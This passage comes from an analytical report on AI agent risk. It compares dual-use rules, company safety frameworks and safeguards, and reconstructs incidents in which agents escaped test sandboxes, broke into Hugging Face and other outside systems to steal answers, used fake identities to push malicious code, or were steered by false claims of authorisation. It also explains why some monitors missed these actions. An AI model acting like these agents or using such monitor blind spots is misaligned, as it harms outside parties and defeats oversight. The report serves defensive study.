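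Some harm that humans instruct a model to do is still possible if the company doesn't release it. An employee can misuse the model internally, and a thief who copies the weights gets roughly what an open release would have provided. An internal agent may also be able to influence how the company trains and tests its next model, which no customer's agent can do.

### How dual-use rules treat intent

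Governments have long faced a similar choice over dual-use research and goods, which have both peaceful and harmful uses. Rules for dangerous biology mostly classify research by what it could enable, while export controls also consider who will receive an item and why.

The US government's *Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* (2024) took effect for federally funded research on 6 May 2025. Its first category covers work with listed agents and toxins that can reasonably be expected both to produce certain results, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, and to yield knowledge or products that someone could misapply with little or no modification. Such work is covered even if the researcher only wants to make a vaccine. The second category covers work expected to create or use an especially dangerous pandemic pathogen. This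 work is dangerous even if nobody misuses it, because the pathogen could escape from the laboratory by accident.

An executive order signed on 5 May 2025 required the White House science office to replace the 2024 policy within 120 days and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order also defines this research by its outcomes, whether researchers seek them or achieve them unintentionally. The 2024 policy and the order treat intent in much the same way, but a laboratory should check its funder's current notice for the exact scope.

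Export controls depend on both what an item is and what the exporter knows about its intended use. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, many listed pathogens and pieces of equipment need a licence. An unlisted item can also need one if the exporter knows that the recipient will use it for chemical or biological weapons, and "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability. For example, an exporter could send an unlisted fermenter to a brewery without a licence but would need one to send it to a weapons programme. The European Union's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 has a similar rule for unlisted items.

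Access programmes such as Project Glasswing resemble this second test because access depends on who the user is and what the work is for. The test mostly doesn't apply to open weights, since the US regulations don't cover most published software and technology, and a developer that posts a file for everyone has no particular recipient to check. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the most advanced closed models' weights but exempted published weights. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

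Checking the end user does little to prevent harmful actions that a model takes unprompted. Such checks make sense for a fermenter, which only makes weapons if someone uses it to, but a model could act harmfully even when its user is honest. The second category of the biology policy is a better analogy for unprompted actions, because it treats the thing itself as a hazard that needs containment whoever handles it.

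### Marginal risk as a test for open models

In 2023 and 2024, much of the argument about open weights concerned marginal risk, meaning the harm a release would add to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Kapoor and colleagues proposed assessing it in six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models.
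3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models increase the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the increase.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They compared earlier studies of misuse with this list and found the research too thin to establish the marginal risk in most areas. They did not conclude that open models were safe.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used the same idea in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

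The test prevents the common mistake of blaming an open model for information that anyone could have found in a library. But its baseline rises with each release. If each new model adds 5% to the risk that its predecessors created, every release looks minor, yet ten of them raise the risk by 63%. A developer should report the total risk as well as the increase.

Marginal risk also works differently for unprompted actions, because an operator who can't get one model may well run another. Suppose operators complete a million runs a month with an existing open model that attacks someone in two runs out of 100,000, which makes 20 attacks a month. A new model that attacks half as often would cut this to 10 if operators switched and completed the same number of runs. But if the new model is so useful that they complete three million runs, there will be 30 attacks, 10 more than before its release.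 A developer that compares only the two models' attack rates will miss this increase.

### OpenAI's worst-case retraining study

In August 2025, before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to measure the most harm somebody could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests and then to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas, biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and gave it web browsing. For hacking, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to break into a system to find hidden text.

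The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" threshold for both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it may have added slightly to biological capability but didn't substantially advance what was already available. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study assumed a hostile user because such a user would obviously try retraining the model, and nobody can prevent that once the weights are public. Testing the original model's refusals would have measured a safeguard that an attacker can remove. The study also assumed that the attacker was highly skilled, with training methods as good as OpenAI's. It was therefore a demanding test of inducibility at the retraining step.

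Like any retraining test, OpenAI's reveals almost nothing about how likely the model is to take harmful actions unprompted. A developer worried about such actions would have to run the released version on ordinary tasks, preferably along with versions that customers have retrained for harmless purposes. Even for hostile users, the test's worst case was limited to what OpenAI could achieve in August 2025, and the weights will still be available when training methods and tools have improved.

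### What has changed since the study

Finding that a retrained open model falls short of the best closed models is less reassuring than it was in 2025. The comparison with o3 mattered because o3 was below the High threshold, and the best closed models no longer are. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the level above High, for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An open model could be much less capable than Astra and still be dangerous.

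How long a restriction on a closed model stays useful depends on how far open-weight models lag behind it. If open-weight models are six months behind the best closed ones at hacking, they would reach Astra's level around March 2027, six months after OpenAI's announcement. Any such date is rough, because models with similar benchmark scores can perform differently on real networks, and the gap could widen or close.

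With a lag of that length, limiting a model's hacking abilities to trusted users would give defenders half a year to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a similar model. The delay would be valuable, but a threat model for instructed attacks should have an end date. Unprompted actions by the restricted model have no such date, because they depend on how its own users run it.

If Mills' sources are right about the models inside Anthropic and OpenAI, open-weight models are further behind those internal models than they are behind the public ones. In that case, the unprompted actions that only the most capable models can carry out will appear first inside the companies that build them.

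### How the frameworks divide misuse from misalignment

AI companies publish frameworks that state which safeguards dangerous capabilities require. The three large American developers all separate misuse from misalignment, but the separation affects their decisions differently.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective from July) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons and depend on how much the model could help people. The lower one applies if the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. A developer should then make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing the weights.

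The third threshold concerns misalignment and depends partly on how people use the model. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. A model used only inside the company can cross it. The company must argue that the systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. Monitoring, restricted access and evidence about the model's propensities can all support this argument. Evidence about propensities would be of little use in the argument about weapons, where somebody is trying to get the harmful behaviour.

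Oddly, the misalignment threshold itself does not depend on where the harmful goal came from. It applies if a system could plausibly carry out the sabotage when directed towards it "either deliberately or inadvertently", so it covers both a goal that somebody planted and one that emerged by accident in training.

The fourth threshold, for AI that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, is the clearest example of how the evidence a developer needs can depend on where harm originates, even when the threshold stays the same. Once a model crosses it, the developer should make three separate arguments: that outside users and thieves, including those backed by powerful states, won't be significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe; that malicious insiders, who could include the chief executive, won't be significantly enabled to cause one; and that the models are unlikely to cause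 one on their own.

None of these thresholds automatically blocks a release. Anthropic describes the arguments as recommendations for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following them on its own. It publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that the model adds little marginal risk because other companies' models pose similar dangers, the board and an independent trust must also approve it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy version that introduced these reports, welcomed the added transparency but noted that it still depends largely on what the company reports about itself.

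OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the same capability threshold whether a harmful action would originate with a human or with the model, but varies the safeguards according to who will use the model. If a model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before external release and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. For biology, High triggers only safeguards against misuse. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the document, pointed out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. That looks like a gap, since an agent with access to laboratory equipment could also do something dangerous that nobody requested. A provision on long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long harmful plan without human direction, partly fills the gap. It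 calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is High or Critical in any category.

In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting this framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with new laws, covers loss of control alongside cyberattacks and weapons. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards by stage: isolation during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment once outsiders have access. Misuse becomes a main concern only at the last stage, which is reasonable for misuse by customers but leaves out malicious employees.

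The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has misuse thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Its thresholds for automating AI research cover both misuse and misalignment, and at the higher levels the company extends its safety reviews to large-scale internal use. The framework also has exploratory thresholds for misalignment alone, based on whether a model could reason and conceal its actions well enough to undermine human control.

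NIST's draft guidance AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, covers only deliberate misuse. Its second version, from January 2025, helps developers anticipate, measure and reduce such misuse before and after release. A developer could follow every recommendation and still have no plan for an agent that attacks a stranger while doing authorised work.

| Framework | Does origin change the threshold? | Does origin change the safeguards or evidence? |
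|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Partly: the misalignment threshold depends on reliance and access as well as capability | Yes: separate arguments about outsiders, insiders and models |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Mostly not: one capability level serves both | Yes: misuse safeguards for external release; for cybersecurity, misalignment safeguards for internal use |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Partly: exploratory thresholds apply only to misalignment | Yes: different mitigations for misuse and misalignment |
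| NIST AI 800-1, January 2025 draft | Not applicable: it covers misuse only | Not applicable |

A shared capability threshold is a good starting point, because a model that can't break into a hardened network can't do so for anyone or on its own. Once it can, whether to let outsiders use it depends on who they might be, and whether to run it inside the company depends on its propensities and permissions. A developer that checks only before public release will decide about internal use too late. OpenAI now wants even earlier checks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error).

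## Choosing safeguards

After a developer decides who can use a model, the people who build and run agents on it have to choose safeguards. Some safeguards are origin-neutral, meaning they work equally well no matter who or what started a harmful action, and others are origin-dependent. The table compares eight common safeguards against instructed, configured, injected and unprompted actions.

| Safeguard | How it works | Origins it covers | How it fails |
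|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | The agent runs in a closed environment with no route to outside systems | All four, for harm to outsiders | Someone leaves a connection open, or the agent finds a flaw in a service it can still reach |
| Narrow permissions | The agent gets only the accounts, files and tools that its task needs | All four, for anything the permissions exclude | Many agents share one powerful password, or the task itself needs dangerous permissions |
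| Human review of outgoing actions | A person approves each post, message or submission before it leaves | Configured, injected and unprompted; instructed only if the reviewer is independent | The reviewer ordered the harm, approves without reading or misjudges what they see |
| Action-blocking classifiers | A second model checks each proposed action and stops dangerous ones | All four, for actions it recognises | Steps that look harmless one at a time add up to an attack, or an exception for authorised work lets it through |
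| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | Instructed, and some injected | People disguise the request, lie about their purpose or retrain an open-weight model |
| Training against recklessness | The developer trains the model not to harm others in order to finish a task | Unprompted and some configured | The rate falls but not to zero, and the model may decide that nothing around it is real |
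| Identity checks | The host verifies who a customer is and what the work is for | Instructed | People use false or stolen identities, and an honest customer's agent can still do harm |
| Account bans | The host closes the account behind a harmful action | Instructed, after the first offence; also stops a badly configured agent | The person returns under another name, or the account's real owner did nothing wrong |

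### What each safeguard acts on

Isolation, narrow permissions, human review and blocking classifiers mostly target the action itself. A closed network connection stops a smear or a break-in without anyone needing to know who wanted it. Identity checks and bans target the user, while refusal training and training against recklessness target the model's dispositions. These four depend on a correct guess about where the harm will come from. For example, refusal training doesn't help when nobody has made a harmful request.

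Even a safeguard that targets the action itself offers no protection against someone who can switch it off. MJ Rathbun's operator ran the agent on their own machine and could have lifted any restriction on it. If the operator had wanted the attack on Shambaugh, isolation would have covered only three of the four origins. A modeller should therefore record who controls each safeguard and not count it as a defence against that person. For an agent on someone's own computer, the only safeguards that cover all four origins may be those controlled by others, such as the checks run by the website where it publishes.

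Training against recklessness reduces harmful actions without eliminating them. In September 2026, Anthropic tested its models on simulated hacking exercises solvable only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these aren't rates for ordinary work. The newer models did severe harm only in runs where they had said that the environment was a simulation. They were right in these tests, but models have misjudged this in real attacks.

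### Anthropic's back-test of its monitors

Anthropic also tested its monitors on three real incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during hacking tests that the company believed were offline. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. An internal research model broke into unrelated systems before it identified them as real. All three models had been instructed to hack something, but nobody had asked for these actions.

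| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live blocking monitors | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Cyber classifiers from public models | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto mode in Claude Code | 66% of actions denied | 55% of actions denied | 7% of actions denied |
| Offline monitor that reads the model's reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged | Flagged, probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

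The live monitors did best, but Anthropic built them after the incidents to catch this kind of escape, so their success is weak evidence of how they would handle a different failure. The cyber classifiers are a better test because Anthropic designed them to stop customers from misusing its models. They triggered almost immediately, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise, and an agent that starts hacking during office work would have no such instructions. But when Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns in every incident, and one flag is enough to end a session. The classifiers would therefore have stopped harm that nobody requested, because they examine what the model does.

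None of these classifiers was running at the time. Anthropic leaves them out of hacking tests because they would flag too much of the intended work.

Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, checks the agent's proposed actions and denies those that break its rules. It tells the agent why, and the agent can then try something else. After three denials in a row, auto mode asks the user. In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone once auto mode had blocked it, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. The internal model rarely resumed its attack after a block, so even a few blocks might have ended the attack, though perhaps too late. A modeller assessing a blocking classifier therefore needs to know both how often it blocks the agent and what the agent does after a block.

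Anthropic suggests that auto mode blocked so few of the internal model's actions because the attack looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode has instructions to allow.

The offline monitor, which reviews records after the event, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. This is because it read the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and treated the attack as permitted. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

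Showing monitors a model's reasoning can still be useful. In the internal model's case, the reasoning revealed the attack, while the monitor flagged nothing in the actions and results themselves. OpenAI says in its technical report on the attack on Hugging Face that its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It would be sensible to run two copies of the monitor, one with the reasoning and one without, and investigate when either raises a flag. This would produce more false alarms, but it would have caught all three of Anthropic's incidents.

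The two copies would also be less likely to fail together. If two monitors each miss 20% of attacks, 4% get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 20% do when they miss the same attacks. Two monitors that both rely on a model's account of its situation could easily miss the same attacks.

### A false claim of authorisation

A person can also mislead a model about what it is doing. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

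Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and people did the rest. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage. In a shorter account, Anthropic counts perhaps four to six critical human decisions per hacking campaign. These figures measure how the work was divided, not who originated the attacks. People chose the targets and decided which stolen data to keep, so the attacks were instructed actions even though Claude did most of the work.

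The campaign also shows that human review can fail when the reviewers are the attackers. Claude paused for their approval before moving from scouting to attack and before using stolen passwords on further systems. A safety engineer might well recommend requiring approval at those same points.

Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the operators got round this by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms testing defences, and by giving Claude tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. The scale and persistence of the activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them, by which time some intrusions had already succeeded.

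False claims like these blur the line between instructed and unprompted action. The group ordered the attacks, but the conversation made them look like an authorised security test. The Opus 4.7 incident looks similar in that respect. When researchers asked the model during its attack whether it had permission to access the real company's systems, it said yes 75% of the time, although nobody had given permission or claimed to. A monitor that sees only the conversation could have trouble distinguishing a model that accepted a lie from one that drew a bad inference from a shared name, and both would look much like an honest security test.

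Further experiments with Opus 4.7 show how much depends on what a model reads about permission. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model found the real company and varied the evidence in front of it:

| What Anthropic added | Runs in which Opus 4.7 accessed or attacked the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69% |
| A record showing that the company was a real, long-established business | About 67% |
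| A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of them only reading data |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Statements about permission made a large difference, while evidence that the company was real made almost none. Clearly stating what is off limits is therefore an easy way for an honest operator to guard against unprompted attacks. It doesn't protect against a dishonest operator, who can claim that those actions are permitted. A developer that trains a model to follow statements about permission should also test how readily the model acts on false ones.

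Checking permission outside the conversation is more reliable. A company hosting a security agent could ask customers to prove that they control the systems they want to test, then block connections to anything else. This would stop both a customer who lies and a model that picks the wrong target, as long as customers can't edit the list of permitted systems themselves.

### What Hugging Face did before it knew the source

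In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) says it had switched off the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking to measure the models' full abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but a more capable internal research model did most of the damage. The agents worked out that Hugging Face might host the test's answers and went to steal them.

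Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. Models had never solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. The break-in was an unprompted action, because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face.

Several of OpenAI's safeguards failed first. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and they found previously unknown flaws in it. Many workloads used the same password for that service, which agents exploited to gain an administrator's powers. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that it did not need to be stopped. After the service broke down on 4 July, OpenAI removed the shared password from new workloads, blocked the flaws it knew about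 and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet by exploiting a different flaw. NIST uses the term "threat shifting" for human adversaries changing their approach to get around safeguards, and these agents did the same without anyone directing them.

Hugging Face knew none of this when it stopped the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, stated that the company had identified an autonomous AI agent system but did not know which model powered it. By then it had already:

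- closed the flaws that let the attacker in;
- removed the attacker from its systems and rebuilt the affected machines;
- cancelled and replaced the stolen credentials, and begun replacing others as a precaution;
- tightened its controls on what could run, and changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day;
- brought in outside investigators, told the police and advised users to replace their access tokens.

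Hugging Face would have needed to do all of this whether the attacker was a criminal gang or a runaway test. When OpenAI called on 20 July about Hugging Face credentials it had found among its agents' files, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary from a security monitoring group, concludes that the AI angle "doesn't change the fix". It recommends giving each account as little access as possible, using credentials that expire quickly, and watching for automated accounts that behave strangely.

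Safeguards aimed at users would have helped much less. The agents got in with credentials that real Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, so an identity check would have pointed to an innocent user, and a ban would have punished that user.

One safeguard against misuse also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their guardrails blocked its requests for containing real attack commands. The guardrails could not distinguish the victim's requests from an attacker's. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives approved defenders fuller use of its models. Identity checks can solve this problem, but a company that might need such access should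 arrange it before an attack.

Knowing the source became important for stopping the agents for good, because only OpenAI could end the tests that had led to the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, the last of them on 13 July. OpenAI stopped the tests only after investigating an alert on 19 July. For most of a week, Hugging Face had shut out these agents but could not prevent the same tests from producing another attack, on itself or on someone else. By 25 July, OpenAI had also stopped all training and use of the internal model. Knowing the source also helped Hugging Face understand the motive, since the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to hacking tests, which makes much more sense as cheating than as espionage.

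In preliminary experiments, OpenAI has since found that the instructions and software around its commercial coding agent can cut models' attacks on out-of-bounds systems during ExploitGym to less than 1% of the original rate. A separate model that reviews risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI tested. OpenAI had also left out these safeguards.

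### When alignment helps the wrong people

If a threat model doesn't distinguish harmful actions that originate with a human from those that originate with the agent, people using it can choose a safeguard that lowers one risk and raises another. Suppose it has a single entry for "the agent attacks someone else's systems", and the proposed safeguard is to train the agent to follow its operator's intentions more closely. That should prevent attacks the operator doesn't want, but it could also make the agent more dependable for an operator who wants to carry out an attack.

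Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see this trade-off in many alignment techniques. They reason that a badly aligned model is a poor tool for catastrophic misuse, because nobody can carry out a long plan through a system that won't reliably do what they want. Alignment techniques make models predictable and useful, and many allow fine control over a model's behaviour. People with bad aims can exploit a model that somebody else has aligned, or use the same techniques to align one with their own goals.

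What a person can do to make a model act harmfully depends on their access to it. A customer who can only send messages has to use those messages to get around the model's safety training. A developer, someone who has stolen the model's weights, or anyone with an open-weight model can also retrain the model or edit its internal representations.

Developers usually train models with feedback to be helpful, honest and harmless. Training for harmlessness helps prevent misuse, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point to evidence that a small amount of further training can undo it. That could leave a model that is still helpful but less likely to refuse harmful requests. They see a similar problem with corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct its goals, because anyone who takes control of such a model can change its goals too.

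Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think that aligning a system inevitably increases the risk of misuse. The philosopher Simon Friederich had argued that a completely aligned system does, by definition, whatever its operators want. They reply that this depends on whose goals the system shares. If its goals included the interests of everyone who matters morally, no group would be left out for it to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power without being controllable enough for catastrophic misuse. They conclude that the effect of real techniques on misuse is an empirical question. They examined only a few techniques and acknowledge that their answer is speculative. They add that alignment techniques could be worth using even if they always increased misuse, depending on how large that increase was and how much the techniques reduced the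 risk from misalignment.

They also suggest safeguards that might avoid the problem. Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, which would make the model harder to persuade to cause harm. External risk assessments, customer identity checks and several independent layers of defence should also lower one risk without raising the other. Identity checks have this effect only if the host keeps its other safeguards, which was not the case in Project Glasswing.

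Some evidence suggests that one safeguard can reduce both risks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 exercises that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, and it was also willing to satisfy a grader by giving advice on making biological weapons. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, it attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models that Anthropic tested attacked in any run. Removing exercises that reward cheating therefore seems likely to reduce unprompted attacks and may make a model less willing to help with some dangerous requests.

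Both the trade-off and the exception seem plausible, and they probably apply to different kinds of training. Teaching a model to do what its operator wants helps any operator, including a malicious one. Teaching it not to harm outsiders should help against both malicious operators and the model's own recklessness. A threat model can keep these risks separate by recording, for any proposed training, the change in how often the model attacks unprompted and the change in how easily someone can get it to attack. If it combines the two into one number, a large improvement in the first could hide a deterioration in the second.

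### An order of work

It usually makes sense to start with origin-neutral safeguards, because they are useful before anyone knows how many of the harmful actions originated with humans. As the example of the 60 smears showed, they can also make it unnecessary to find out.

1. **Limit what the agent can reach.** Remove network connections, accounts and tools that the task doesn't need, and give each agent its own credentials. Anthropic now asks outside testers of its unreleased models to check their isolation by having the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. It also asks them to confirm that every task has a solution, since agents with impossible tasks tend to look for other ways through.

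2. **State the limits as instructions.** Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access". If the second statement turns out to be false, the model may conclude that the internet it has found is fake.

3. **Block dangerous actions as they happen.** A classifier should examine the actions with and without the model's reasoning, and somebody has to respond to its alerts. OpenAI's staff are now supposed to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This is a better default than the one in June, when the test continued.

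4. **Put a person in front of actions that are hard to undo.** The reviewer should be someone other than the person who gave the agent its task. Reviewers also need a good reason to dismiss a warning. Anthropic found that its own reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms.

5. **Estimate the harm that remains, by origin.** If most of it is instructed, the next things to add are identity checks, refusal training and bans. If most of it is unprompted, training against recklessness is likely to help more. Configured harm calls for better default settings and advice to operators. For injected harm, the agent should not read strangers' text while it holds passwords or can publish.

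6. **Test again after any retraining.** Measure both propensity and inducibility, with the other safeguards switched off.

This order doesn't work for some agents. A security company's agent has to attack systems, so a classifier that blocks attacks would make it useless, and the company can't isolate it if the customer's systems are online. The company then has to start with identity checks and proof that the customer controls the target. It can still block every connection to systems outside the agreed list, and it should do so however trustworthy the customer is.

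## Investigating who or what started an incident

When an agent does harm despite the safeguards, somebody has to stop it and then decide how much effort to put into attribution, which means finding out who or what started the action. The people who run the agent usually need to know more about this than the victim does. Hugging Face could shut out its intruder without knowing whose agents were responsible, but OpenAI had to learn why its agents had attacked before it could decide what to change in its tests.

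| Step | What to do | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain | Stop the runs, cut connections, cancel credentials | Whether the harm has stopped | Who or what started it |
| Preserve logs | Copy prompts, messages, actions, reasoning and network records before anything overwrites them | The order of events and which accounts acted | Anything people said or did outside the logged channels |
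| Reconstruct instructions and permissions | List what people told the agent, what it could reach and which safeguards were on | Whether anyone asked for the action, and what made it possible | Whether the agent would have acted differently under other instructions |
| Replay with one factor changed | Restart the agent many times from a copy of the record, with simulated tools | How much that factor changes the rate of harmful actions | Whether the simulation matches the original conditions |
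| Revise the diagnosis | Compare the results with the first explanation | Which remedies are still missing | Whether the same causes operate elsewhere |

Containing an incident can destroy evidence about it. If a website deletes an agent's account, it removes the harmful posts but also the public record of what the agent did. Shambaugh asked MJ Rathbun's operator to shut the agent down, but asked GitHub to leave the agent's account in place.

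### MJ Rathbun: working from public traces

Shambaugh had no access to the agent's machine, so he worked from what the agent had left in public. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI.

The timing is good evidence that software did most of the work. The rejected code, the attack and the apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the research and long posts came too quickly for a person to have done them by hand. But an operator could have typed a one-sentence instruction and left the agent to do the rest just as quickly.

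The writing style has the same limitation. The agent's posts are full of dashes, bold text, headings and lists, as machine-written posts often are. The operator's own post wanders and contains spelling mistakes. It also has curly apostrophes where the agent's posts have straight ones, which suggests that the operator wrote it in a word processor and pasted it in. These differences are evidence of two writers, but an agent acting on orders would presumably have written in its usual style too.

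We can express this using odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the agent acted alone ÷ chance of the evidence if the operator directed it)

By Shambaugh's figures, the agent is 3.75 times as likely to have acted without human direction as with it. Machine-like prose is about equally likely in either case, so it doesn't change those odds. A single finding that was four times as likely if a human directed the agent would make direction slightly more likely than undirected action.

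The evidence about whether a person directed the attack mostly concerns motives. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't look like trolling, and there was little reason to expect the post to attract much attention. But the operator could have messaged the agent at any time during the 59 hours, waited six days to come forward and gave what Shambaugh considered a half-hearted apology. Somebody also launched a cryptocurrency named after Rathbun within two hours of the story taking off on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. That would have given the operator a financial motive, but Shambaugh thinks unconnected opportunists are more likely to have launched it. Évelyne, a reader commenting on his post, thought the attack was too unlike the agent's earlier posts and suspected that a person was role-playing through the agent.

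Shambaugh also considered the agent's personality file. The agent had published a copy, which matched the operator's except that the last several lines were missing. However, the operator could upload posts to the agent's blog, so the two copies may not be independent. The file has some mistakes that look human, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", and other lines that read like a model's work. Shambaugh therefore split his 75% between an operator who wrote a combative file and an agent that edited its own file to be combative, without giving separate odds. In the terms used here, he couldn't tell whether the attack was configured or unprompted.

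Nobody could check the operator's account because the operator stayed anonymous and no activity logs are available beyond the agent's actions on GitHub. The most useful records would be the operator's messages during the 59 hours and a dated history of changes to the personality file. The operator could have altered both before releasing them. The model providers might have more trustworthy copies, but the operator had switched between several of them, so an investigator would have needed help from them all.

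### AISI's July incident

AISI had much better evidence because it ran the agents itself and kept their transcripts. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour. Its staff then reviewed 122 runs of hacking exercises in two simulated networks. They found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs.

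| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so these were not 19 separate incidents. The runs also weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these. Some of the nine Mythos 5 runs might therefore have gone differently without an earlier one.

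Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) describes the worst run, in which the agent first tried the permitted methods and failed. It then noticed that a test machine was contacting GitHub, and concluded that malware in a GitHub project might reach that machine. The project it chose belonged to people with no connection to the test. When an outside developer warned that the agent's code was malicious, the agent created another false identity to vouch for the code. The run ended only when the agent used up its allowance of text.

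Four things contributed to the incident, and AISI had different evidence about each.

In some runs, the task prompt mistakenly prohibited access to the network that the agent needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the prohibited route in 7 of 10 runs with this fault. This count is separate from the 10 runs with actions on the live internet. AISI also found unsanctioned behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access), because this had seemed unnecessary with models trained to behave well.

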